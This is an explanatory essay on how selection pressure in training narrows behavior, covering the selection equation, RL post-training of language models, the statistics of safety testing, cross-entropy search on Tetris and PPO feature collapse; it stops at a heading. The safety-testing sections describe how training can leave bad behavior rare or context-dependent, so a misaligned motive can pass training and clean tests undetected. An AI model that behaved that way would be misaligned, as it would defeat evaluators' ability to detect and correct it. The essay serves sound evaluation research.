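# Loss of Behavioral Diversity Under Selection Pressure, and What It Hides From Evaluators

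## How selection narrows behavior, and what a test can see of it

Behavioral diversity falls when a process keeps the behavior that scores well and drops the rest. This happens in search algorithms that copy their best candidates, game-playing programs that learn from points, and language models that learn from human or automatic feedback. In each case the cause is selection pressure, meaning any training or search step that makes higher-scoring behavior more common and lower-scoring behavior rarer.

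This narrowing matters for safety testing. Suppose a model used to respond to a request in many ways, some of them bad, and after training a test finds only a few kinds of response, all good. The bad behavior may be gone. It may also remain, but occur too rarely for the test to catch or only in situations the test no longer covers. Both cases can produce the same clean result, and simple arithmetic shows how different they can be.

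### The selection equation

Population biology has a one-line model of selection. Each type in a population has a share and a fitness, which is the number of copies it leaves. One round of selection then gives

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Dividing by the average fitness keeps the shares adding up to one. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the average and shrinks if it is below.

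Take three ways a model might respond to one request: carefully, sloppily or harmfully. Let their fitnesses be 3, 2 and 1, and their starting shares 40%, 40% and 20%. The average fitness is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, so after one round the careful response has a share of 0.4 × 3 / 2.2, or 54.5%. Further rounds go like this:

| Round | Careful | Sloppy | Harmful | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
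| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.20 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 36.4% | 9.1% | 2.45 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 29.6% | 3.7% | 2.63 |
| 5 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.18% | 2.88 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0008% | 2.98 |

The harmful response's share falls to about one in 120,000 by round 10 and one in 7 billion by round 20. It never reaches zero, because a positive share times a positive fitness is still positive. The support is the set of behaviors with any probability above zero, and the tail is the part of the support so improbable that a few samples will rarely show it. This kind of selection moves behavior into the tail without changing the support.

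In a finite population, such as a hundred animals or a hundred candidate programs, a share of 0.0008% would be less than a thousandth of one member, so in practice the type dies out. A language model is closer to an infinite population because it computes a probability for every possible next word, using a formula whose results always exceed zero. Its output distribution (the probabilities it gives to all its possible responses to one fixed input) therefore keeps nearly every response in its support unless the operator excludes unlikely words.

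Selection also reduces the variety it acts on. In each round, average fitness rises by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. In the example, that gain is 0.25 in the first round and less than 0.006 in the eleventh, because by then almost every response is careful and fitness varies little.

### Language models under selection

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make it an assistant, such as fine-tuning it on example answers or on judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of post-training, the model produces responses, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez et al., 2025) describes RL as amplifying behaviors the model already learned in pretraining, which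 is what we would expect from a selection process.

The resemblance is mathematical. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define each response's weight as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new probability is then the old probability times the weight, which is the selection equation again. (Preference tuning has the same form at its optimum, with a weight that rises with the reward.) From this they derive the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. For any trait that can be read from the text alone, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the weight.

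A trait can spread without anyone rewarding it if it turns up more often in the responses that gain probability. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included a hint from another person, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The reward depended only on the correct answer. They then measured how far wrong hints pulled the model's answers, and the covariance closely predicted how that pull changed over training. The equation follows from algebra, but the experiment shows that one can estimate the covariance from sampled responses, at least in a model of half a billion parameters. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

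Real training can narrow behavior more than differences in score would explain. In the selection equation, two equally fit types keep the same ratio. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, built a toy model of RL with three possible actions, two of them equally good, and the ratio between those two drifted. The update to each action depends on both how much better than average it is and how often the model samples it, so whichever good action starts out more common gets larger updates and eventually dominates. With small batches of samples, chance in the first few steps can determine which one dominates. Geodesic warns that the toy model does not prove that large language models do the same.

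Evidence from language models, though, suggests that variety can run out. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied RL on problems whose answers a program can check. They count two solutions as the same strategy if training updates raise and lower their probabilities together. The resulting groups roughly match the methods a mathematician would recognize. Across two model families and five training recipes, accuracy on competition mathematics first improved and then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to training that concentrates probability on a single strategy, when decent accuracy across many problems requires several. Their proof depends on assumptions about learning rates and response lengths, and it allows for some runs that avoid the drop.

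When Huang and colleagues used prompts to probe for the other strategies, they found them increasingly inaccessible, which is closer to removal than to hiding. A forum post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, describes the opposite for fine-tuning on examples. In its example, a model that has learned from a rude writer called Larry and two polite writers shifts toward the polite ones, but Larry stays somewhere in its learned distribution. The post presents this as an intuition rather than a result. Either outcome is possible, probably depending on the behavior and how long the training ran.

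Training also can't directly penalize a response that is never sampled. In the arithmetic experiment, each run drew eight responses to each of 1,600 questions, 12,800 in all. A response with a probability of one in 120,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing even once. If it never appears, its probability may still change indirectly, falling as other responses become more likely or rising because an update changed something related.

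### The two axes of a test

A tester chooses which inputs to try and how many outputs to sample for each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat these as the two axes of safety evaluation and point out that most existing work focuses on the first. It collects many prompts, or searches for adversarial ones, and samples one or a few responses to each. They instead study query risk, the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular input. For some inputs, they needed 10,000 or more samples before a harmful response appeared.

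A test that draws one response per prompt cannot distinguish a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of responding harmfully to any prompt from one that always responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand and never to the others. With 300 random prompts, either model has a 74% chance of giving no harmful responses. Repeating the same prompts would eventually reveal the first model's harmful behavior, but revealing the second's would require new prompts.

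The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the choice of each next word favors the most likely ones, also matters. At a temperature of 1.0, the model samples responses in proportion to its own probabilities. At zero, it always takes the most likely next word (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Three hundred greedy responses to one prompt therefore count as one observation and contain no information about the tail.

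### The rule of three

If a test of n independent trials finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. When each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

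Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper credits the formula to the statistician James Hanley and suggests it for series of more than 30 patients.

For 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Suppose the model answers a million queries a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure probability, again assuming independence, so a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The clean test doesn't show that the rate is close to 1%, but it doesn't rule out a rate just below that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about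 three million clean trials, and at exactly that rate the model would still fail once a day on average, as Angell and colleagues note.

In the earlier example, a test of 300 draws would most likely find no harmful responses after five, ten or twenty rounds of selection, even though their frequency differs greatly. After five rounds, the harmful response makes up 0.18% of responses, or about 1,800 a day at a million queries a day, and the test would miss it 58% of the time. After ten rounds, there would be about eight a day, and the test would miss them more than 99% of the time. After twenty rounds, there would be about one every 19 years.

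Tests that find no harm still provide evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of this evidence by comparing two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. If 520 prompts produce no harm and p is 1%, the odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of almost 14, which is stronger evidence than a single observed harm would be. If p is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to test for common kinds of harm, but they provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

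All of this requires independent trials, and published zeros often don't come from such trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one early zero or near-zero result per developer. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to thirty attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can go directly into the formula as n. A "0%" with no denominator is worse, since it might be a small number rounded down. The paper's selection covers too few documents to show how common such reporting is.

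### Four readings of a clean test

If a model passes with no bad behavior in any trial, the result can mean four things, and more than one may be true of the same model.

Saying that a behavior was removed from a language model has to mean that its probability is so low, on every input the model will meet, that nobody will ever see it, since the probability can hardly be exactly zero. One in 7 billion may well be low enough. Passive testing can't establish a probability that low, but determined attempts to bring the behavior out can add a lot of evidence. Kaur illustrates this with a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a passive test for a harm with a rate of 0.1%.

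Selection made the behavior rare on the inputs the tester tried, and sampling more outputs for those same inputs would reveal it.

When training has made a behavior depend on a context that the test lacks, drawing more samples does not reveal it. Geodesic illustrates this with a second toy model, in which training acts on a mixture of motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one produce identical actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Three runs that started with different mixtures had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside training. The rule of three still holds, but its 3/n bound applies only to inputs like those in the test.

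A test can miss a behavior because the tester didn't look for it or used a scoring program that let the bad responses through. For example, the tester may have scored responses for dangerous instructions while the model was flattering its users. Hitchhiking traits are easy to miss, because nobody rewarded them and so nobody may think to measure them. Clinical studies can miss side effects in the same way. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of clinical studies, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

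## Cross-entropy search on Tetris and early convergence in evolutionary algorithms

In the earlier example with three responses, running out of variety did no harm because the careful response was the best one available. But search algorithms often run out of variety before they find better solutions, and then they can no longer improve. Researchers call this premature convergence. It is easy to see in the cross-entropy method, which stores its remaining variety as an explicit number.

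### Sample, score, keep, refit

The cross-entropy method looks for good values for a set of parameters, such as the weights a Tetris program uses to compare moves. It maintains a probability distribution over possible settings instead of a single best guess. For numerical parameters this is usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance for each parameter. Each round has four steps:

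1. Draw a sample of settings, for example 100, from the current distribution.
2. Score each setting.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction, often 10%. These settings are the elite.
4. Replace the distribution with the one that best fits the elite. For a Gaussian, this means taking the elite's mean and variance.

The name comes from the last step, since cross-entropy is the measure of distance between distributions that defines the best fit.

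The operations researcher Reuven Rubinstein originally developed the cross-entropy method in 1997 to estimate the probability of rare events, such as a telephone network rejecting a call. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) illustrates it with a small network whose five links have random lengths. The task is to estimate the probability that the shortest path across the network is at least 2 units long, which happens about 13 times in a million. Direct simulation needed 100 million samples to estimate this probability with a relative error of 3%.

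The cross-entropy method instead lengthens the links in stages. In each round it draws 1,000 networks, keeps the 10% with the longest shortest paths and refits the distribution. The cutoff for the elite rose from 0.575 in the first round to 2 in the fifth. A final 100,000 samples then came from a distribution in which long paths were common. Each sample counted in proportion to how probable it was under the original distribution relative to the new one. The estimate had the same 3% error and took three seconds instead of nearly two hours. (The approach can also estimate how often a language model gives rare harmful outputs.)

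Rubinstein soon adapted the technique to optimization by treating the best solution as a rare event. The optimization version leaves out the reweighting because its starting distribution is arbitrary. This makes narrowing more dangerous, because an optimizer that concentrates on a small region stops searching elsewhere. An estimator can concentrate the same way and still give the right probability, since the weights correct for it.

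### Three standard deviations and no further

Take a single parameter and a score that rises with it forever, like a straight slope with no top. The best 10% of a Gaussian sample lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. That slice has its own mean, 1.755 standard deviations above the old one. Its variance is 1 + 1.28 × 1.755 − 1.755², or about 0.169 of the old variance, so its standard deviation is 0.411 of the old one. Repeating the refit gives the following, in units of the initial standard deviation:

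| Round | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.755 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 0.0001 |

Each step is 0.411 times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to 1.755 / (1 − 0.411), or 2.98. The search therefore stops about three initial standard deviations from where it started, even though the score keeps rising beyond that point. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so these numbers hold for any score that always rises with the parameter, however steeply.

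Changing the elite fraction doesn't help much. If the search keeps the top half, the spread shrinks more slowly, but each step is shorter and the total distance is only 2.0. Keeping the top 1% gives 3.9.

The usual remedy is to add a constant amount of variance, Z, after each refit. On the slope, the variance then settles at about 1.2 × Z, the level at which each round removes as much variance as was added. The mean keeps moving by about 1.9 times the square root of Z each round, so the search never stops.

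Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, ran cross-entropy search with and without added noise on a problem with two situations, two possible actions in each, and one parameter per situation. They started with a variance of 0.1, drew 500 parameter settings per round, and kept the best 50. Without noise, the variance collapsed and the search settled on a suboptimal policy. When they added a variance of 0.05 each round, the search reached the optimum from all three starting points they tried.

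The slope calculation suggests why. An initial variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of 0.32, so the search can travel roughly 0.95 in total. If each parameter is the log-odds of one action, moving that far raises the action's probability from 50% to only about 72%, while the optimal policy takes the better action every time. With the added noise, the search can keep moving about 0.43 per round.

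The collapse also depends on which mean the refit uses to measure the elite's spread. The standard method uses the elite's own mean. *CEM-RL* (Pourchot and Sigaud, 2018), which combines cross-entropy search with gradient training, uses the previous mean, so the distance the search has just moved counts as spread. On a straight slope, with the top half kept and equally weighted, the standard deviation then stays exactly the same from round to round. *CEM-RL* still adds extra variance to prevent premature convergence, and reduces that addition as training goes on.

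### Tetris with and without noise

In *Learning Tetris Using the Noisy Cross-Entropy Method*, István Szita and András Lőrincz (2006) added noise to the search to prevent early convergence in a harder problem. Their program tried the current piece in every possible column and orientation and scored each resulting board with a weighted sum of 21 features: the heights of the ten columns, the nine height differences between neighboring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes. The search had to find the weights.

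Each weight's distribution started with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. In each round, the search tested 100 sets of weights on one game each and selected the best ten as the elite. Szita and Lőrincz ran the search without noise, with constant noise (Z = 4), and with noise that fell steadily from Z = 5 to zero by round 50. Noise greatly improved the scores. The decreasing schedule produced the best program, which averaged 350,000 rows per game, almost a hundred times as many as earlier reinforcement learning programs.

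They ran each condition only once, because the three runs took a month. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, wrote a faster simulator and ran each condition ten times:

| Noise added each round | Average rows per game at the end, across ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 to 3,000 |
| Constant | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Decreasing to zero | 5,000 to 250,000 |

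The benefit of noise held up, since the worst run with noise beat the best run without it. The decreasing schedule again produced the single best program, at 240,000 rows, but its apparent advantage did not hold up, because constant noise was better on average and much more consistent. Each average comes from 30 games and has a 37% margin of error, so 240,000 is compatible with the original 350,000.

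The runs without noise stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Selection in Tetris acts on 21 weights at once, so each one should lose variance more slowly than in the one-dimensional example. However, small samples also reduce variance. Ten numbers vary less around their own average than around the true mean of the distribution they came from, so if the refit divides by ten when it computes the variance, it underestimates the true variance by a tenth on average. Even a weight with no effect on the score would therefore keep only about 12% of its variance after 20 rounds and 0.02% after 80. This random loss is called drift, and Geodesic also found it between two equally good actions in its toy model.

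Drift and selection may also explain why the decreasing schedule was so unreliable. Once the noise reached zero, the remaining variance could collapse wherever the search happened to be. Thiery and Scherrer didn't test this explanation, but they did test whether the problem came from scoring each set of weights on only one game, since Tetris scores vary a lot between games. Playing more games per set got the search to its best level in fewer rounds, but the final programs were no better.

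The cross-entropy method can still be a good optimizer. *Fitting Laguerre tessellation approximations to tomographic image data* (Spettl, Brereton and colleagues, 2015) uses it to fit geometric models to three-dimensional images of crystal grains, because gradient descent got stuck in local minima. A search that begins with a wide distribution can pass over small local minima that would trap one starting at a single point, but it has to find the right region before its variance becomes too small to keep exploring.

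### When every sample is the same

The cross-entropy method also works on problems made of yes-or-no choices. The distribution then consists of one probability per choice, and each refit sets that probability to the share of the elite with a yes for that choice. De Boer and colleagues demonstrate this with a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, scoring each guess by how many positions match. They draw 50 guesses per round, keep the best five, and find the whole string by the third round.

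After the first round, four of the ten probabilities were already exactly 0 or 1. All four were correct, but the search could not have fixed a wrong one, because later samples would never contain the other value. Even if a position had no effect on the score, five elite guesses would agree on it by chance one time in 16. This refit can reduce a behavior's probability to zero, which the selection equation cannot do.

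Users of the method therefore smooth the update:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × share of the elite

With α below 1, no probability reaches exactly 0 or 1 in a finite number of rounds. For a constant α, however, the probabilities still converge with probability 1 to a string of zeros and ones, so the search settles on one fixed answer. A small enough α can bring the chance that the search generates the optimum at some point as close to 1 as the user likes. The original theorem is in *Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (2007), by Costa and colleagues. Szita and Lőrincz restate it in *Online Variants of the Cross-Entropy Method* (2008), where they call these results "rather weak" and describe the algorithm as a "trapped random walk", whose probabilities wander up and down as they converge to 0 or 1.

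Wu and Kolonko, in *Asymptotic Properties of a Generalized Cross Entropy Optimization Algorithm*, prove that with a constant α, the samples also freeze. After some round, every sample is the same solution, which may not be optimal. This happens because a value missing from the elite loses the same fraction of its probability every round. Its expected number of appearances over all remaining rounds is therefore finite, and there is a positive chance that it never appears again. Wu and Kolonko compare this to genetic drift.

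To guarantee that the search eventually generates an optimal solution, α has to shrink over time. For a string of L choices, Wu and Kolonko show that the following condition is enough, where αₘ is the value of α in round m:

the sum over all rounds t of [(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₜ)]ᴸ is infinite

Setting α in round t to 1/(L × (t + 1)) satisfies this condition. For ten choices, α is about 0.001 by round 100, so no probability can change by more than a tenth of a percentage point in a round. In practice, users may prefer larger samples. On one simple test problem, Wu and Kolonko prove that a search with constant α is very likely to succeed on long strings if the sample size grows slightly faster than L². They also construct schedules for which the search is certain to generate an optimum and its probabilities converge, but they could not prove that the probabilities converge to the optimum,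 so the user would need to save the best solution when it appears.

Selection can also leave part of a program's behavior untouched. In *Cross-Entropy method*, Dambreville (2018) gives an example in which a program faces one of two situations at random and chooses between two actions. Depending on the action, the payoff is 0 or 1 in the poor situation and 2 or 3 in the rich one. Selection keeps the top 10% of outcomes, which almost always come from the rich situation, so the program learns the right action there but keeps choosing at random in the poor one. Its average payoff stalls at 1.75 when 2 is possible. Someone who examined only the top outcomes would see a program that always acts correctly.

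### Takeover time

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones, and vary the copies by changing them at random (mutation) or combining two of them. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb calculated how quickly copying alone removes variety from a population. They define takeover time as the number of generations until copies of the best candidate fill all but one place in the population.

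One common way to choose parents is a tournament: draw s candidates at random and copy the best of them. The overall best candidate wins any tournament it enters. If its copies make up a share P of the population, a tournament misses all of them with probability (1 − P)ˢ, so the share of everything else goes from 1 − P to (1 − P)ˢ in one generation. Starting from a single copy in a population of n, the share of everything else after t generations is (1 − 1/n) raised to the power sᵗ. Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for t gives, approximately,

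takeover time = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

With 100 candidates and tournaments of two, copies of the best candidate fill the population in about nine generations. Their share rises from 1% to 15% in four generations, 47% in six and 92% in eight. A population of 10,000 would take only about 16 generations, since the time grows with the logarithm of the population size. Raising the tournament size to ten cuts the time for 100 candidates to under three generations.

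The formula leaves out mutation and recombination, which supply new variety. It gives the time available for them to produce something better before the population consists of near-copies of one candidate. If that candidate is at a local peak, where every small change lowers the score, the search is likely to stay there for a long time.

### Searching for novelty

Slower selection gives a search more time, but it doesn't help if the score favors the wrong behavior. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied this by evolving small neural networks to control simulated robots in mazes. Ordinary selection scored each robot by how close it ended up to the exit. In the harder maze, a dead end came close to the exit, so robots that drove into it scored better than robots partway along the real route.

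Their alternative, novelty search, scored each robot without regard to the exit. The score was the average distance between the robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. A robot that ended where many others had ended scored badly, so a behavior's score fell as it became common.

On the hard maze, novelty search reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting robots for closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40, so it did about as well as selecting them at random, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search and selection for closeness both solved an easier maze in every run, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations.

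These results depend on how the researchers measured novelty. Final position is a useful measure in a closed maze because a robot can end up in only so many places, and one of them is the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could wander off into empty space and still count as novel, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. It would probably have the same problem in other spaces with many useless ways to be different.

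Quality-diversity algorithms select for the ordinary score as well as variety. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a few characteristics of behavior, such as a robot's speed and how often each foot touches the ground, and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm picks a stored solution at random, mutates it, tests the result and finds the cell that matches its behavior. If the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution, the new one goes in. Solutions compete only within a cell, so a fast walker with a high score can't replace a slow one in another cell.

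In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues used such an archive to store about 13,000 ways of walking for a six-legged robot. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried gaits from the archive, using each result to choose the next, and in less than two minutes it found one that worked. A search that kept only the fastest gait would have had nothing else to try. AI safety researchers use similar archives to collect different kinds of attacks on language models.

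An archive preserves variety only in the characteristics the user chose. Within a cell, the best solution replaces all others, including ones that differ in some way the grid doesn't measure.

### What a flat score means

People often plot or report only the best score so far in a search. In Thiery and Scherrer's runs without noise, that score would have been nearly flat from about round 20 to round 80, as it would be if the search had found the best possible weights. The variance doesn't distinguish early convergence from finding the best weights either, because it is close to zero in both cases.

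Repeating a search can show whether it stopped early. The ten runs without noise used identical settings but ended anywhere from 100 to 3,000 rows, so most of them must have stopped short of what the method could reach. Another test would be to restart a finished run with fresh variance. If the score then rises, the search was stuck.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a search has found the best possible program. All ten runs with constant noise ended between 100,000 and 200,000 rows, which looks like a ceiling. Thiery and Scherrer then kept the same method and constant noise but replaced the 21 features with eight others, six from a program that Pierre Dellacherie had tuned by hand and two new ones. The resulting program averaged 35 million rows. The earlier runs had probably come close to the best that their features allowed, but an evaluator could not have told from their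 scores how much better other features would be.

Some of this carries over to training a single neural network by gradient descent in reinforcement learning, where the network's possible outputs take the place of the population. If the sampled outputs are all alike, their scores are alike too, and the update gets little information about which outputs to favor. Developers can add randomness for the same reason that Szita and Lőrincz added variance, with a similar trade-off. In the two-situation problem, Dadashi and colleagues tried a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. The bonus sped up gradient training, but the final policy was suboptimal because it still chose actions partly at random. A flat training score is as ambiguous for a network as for a Tetris search.

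The limit of three standard deviations doesn't apply to training a single network, because there is no distribution over its weights that shrinks with every round, and the developer sets the size of each update separately. In the two-situation problem, plain gradient training slowed greatly when a policy was nearly deterministic but eventually reached the optimum, while cross-entropy search without noise never did. That comparison favors gradient training somewhat, because Dadashi and colleagues computed the updates exactly, so even very improbable actions contributed. Updates estimated from a limited number of samples usually miss such actions.

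Takeover time doesn't apply directly either, since it describes whole candidates replacing one another. Gradient training changes one set of weights that all of the network's outputs share, so an update for one input can make behavior on other inputs more or less varied, even inputs that weren't in the training data.

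## Game-playing agents whose internal representations collapse

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and computes its output from them. Training can make the features less varied, as well as the outputs. In representation collapse, the features vary along only a few directions, so the network can distinguish fewer inputs. Researchers have studied this closely in agents that learn video games and simulated robot control, where the score can look good while the features deteriorate.

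### Feature rank and capacity loss

Suppose a network has three neurons in its last hidden layer, and we record their values in three game situations:

| Situation | Healthy network | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy on the left | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Enemy above | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 4, 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 6, 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. The healthy network's features have rank 3. In the collapsed network, every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 0), so the rank is 1. The collapsed network's third neuron is dead, meaning it outputs zero in every situation.

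The final layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With the healthy features, it can score any action highest in any situation. With the collapsed features, if it scores dodging higher than shooting both when the enemy is on the left and when the enemy is on the right, it must also do so when the enemy is above, because the features for that situation are halfway between those for the other two.

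Real features are rarely exact multiples of each other, so researchers count only the directions in which the features vary substantially. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) uses the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the variation, calculated from the matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the features extend in each direction. If the singular values are 10, 5 and 0.5, their squares are 100, 25 and 0.25. The first two squares make up 99.8% of the total, so the feature rank is 2. Other studies use the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum. For the same singular values, it is 2.1.

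Capacity loss measures how well the network can still learn, whereas feature rank describes its current state. To measure it, researchers copy the network partway through training and train the copy, for a fixed time, to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialized network. The remaining error is the capacity loss. Because these outputs are unrelated to the game, a higher error in later copies means the network is getting worse at fitting new targets in general.

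The broader term is plasticity loss. A survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by comparison with a new network:

plasticity loss = error after training from the current weights − error after training from fresh random weights

Both networks get the same task and the same training budget. A positive value means that a new network would learn the task better.

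### What PPO's clipping should prevent

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), published in 2017, is one of the most popular ways to train such agents. One network, the actor, gives a probability for each action in each situation. Another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. After the agent plays for a while, the training program estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic predicted. The program then goes over the recorded play several times to make actions with a positive advantage more likely, before it discards the recording and collects a new one.

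Reusing the recording saves playing time, but the advantages describe the policy that collected the data, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. PPO therefore tracks a ratio r for each recorded action, its new probability divided by its old one. (This is the weight in the selection equation.) For an action with advantage A, it maximizes the smaller of

r × A and clip(r) × A

where clip(r) is r limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a good action that started at 50% stops contributing to the update once it reaches 55%, and a bad one stops at 45%. This should keep the new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one, where the advantages still hold. But clipping only switches off an action's own push. It doesn't hold the probability in place if something else is pushing it.

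### Collapse in Atari and MuJoCo

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Atari agents learned from screen images for 100 million frames and had 512 neurons in their feature layer. The MuJoCo agents trained for 5 million steps and had 64 neurons in that layer. Each robot task was run with two different activation functions. To vary how much the agents reused their data, the researchers made 4, 6 or 8 passes over each batch of data on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on MuJoCo, with five runs of each setting.

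As an agent improves, it reaches new situations, so its inputs change. More passes over the same data fit the network more tightly to it before new data arrives. The experiments varied only data reuse, so their evidence on changing inputs is indirect. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports that PPO's feature rank rose when the agent played more copies of a game at once, which suggests that fresh, varied data helps.

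Pre-activations, the inputs to the feature neurons, grew larger in every task. Feature rank eventually declined in five of the six Atari games and in seven of the eight robot versions. In three Atari games and three of the four robot tasks, the score then collapsed at about the same time as the rank fell to almost nothing. More passes made the pre-activations grow faster and the rank fall sooner, but agents still collapsed with the standard four passes on two games, Phoenix and NameThisGame, when they trained for long enough (up to 200 million steps on Phoenix).

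Someone watching only the score would have had little warning, because the learning curve could look normal while the pre-activations grew and the rank declined. The score did not clearly fall until the rank had already collapsed. If they had stopped the run before then, they would have seen a good score and approved a deteriorating agent. *AltNet* (2025) describes a similar pattern in soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning method, where rank fell and inactive neurons accumulated while performance at first appeared stable.

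Monitoring the rank would have given earlier warning. It would also have given false alarms, at least within the training time, because the rank declined in more games than the score did.

### How poor features defeat the clipping

PPO limits how far an update for one situation can move the policy in that situation. This limit relies on updates for other situations having little effect there, which is roughly true when the situations' features point in different directions, but not when they are multiples of each other.

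Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with two situations, x and y, whose features have collapsed to a single number. Suppose this number is 1 for x and 3 for y, and one of two actions is good in both situations and starts at a probability of 50%. The network multiplies the gap between the two actions' weights by the feature, so as updates widen the gap, the good action's probability rises faster in y. It reaches its limit of 55% there when it is still at 51.7% in x. Clipping then stops the updates from y, but the updates from x keep widening the gap because x has not reached its own limit. By the time x reaches 55%, y is at 64.6%, almost three times the permitted increase. If the features had opposite signs, each situation's updates would instead lower the good action's probability in the other.

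The same thing seems to happen in full-sized agents. On Phoenix, Moalla and colleagues found no significant relationship between rank and violations of the clipping range while the features were rich. Once the rank fell to single digits, the ratios dropped far below the range. On MuJoCo, some ratios moved toward zero or infinity before the collapse. Poor features weaken the clipping, and the large updates that follow can damage the features further.

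The agents did not recover. In the collapsed Atari agents, all the feature neurons were dead. These neurons output zero and pass back no learning signal when their input is negative. With the whole layer dead, the layers below it get no signal, and only the constants in the final layer can still change. Capacity loss rose sharply around the collapse, and each new recording produced less improvement in PPO's objective. On Phoenix, the critic's features still had high rank, so they had not caused the failure.

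Ordinary training could not reverse the collapse, but other methods might. Klein and colleagues report that resetting some or all of a network's weights restores learning in many agents, although it can also erase what they have learned.

### Proximal Feature Optimization

Moalla and colleagues' remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), extends the trust region to the features. It penalizes the squared distance between the current pre-activations and those of the policy that collected the data. It uses pre-activations because dead neurons would block the gradient from a penalty on the features themselves.

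With PFO, none of the five runs in each of the three reuse settings collapsed on Phoenix or NameThisGame. The agents had higher feature rank, fewer dead neurons and lower capacity loss, and their probability ratios stayed closer to the clipping range. The best scores also rose slightly. The penalty's strength was not tuned, so better results may be possible. PFO was tested on the tasks with the worst collapses, and the researchers claim only that it mitigates the problem across all of them.

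PFO's success doesn't prove that low rank caused the collapse, because the penalty also limits pre-activation growth and the overall size of each policy change, and either effect might have helped.

### Cause or symptom

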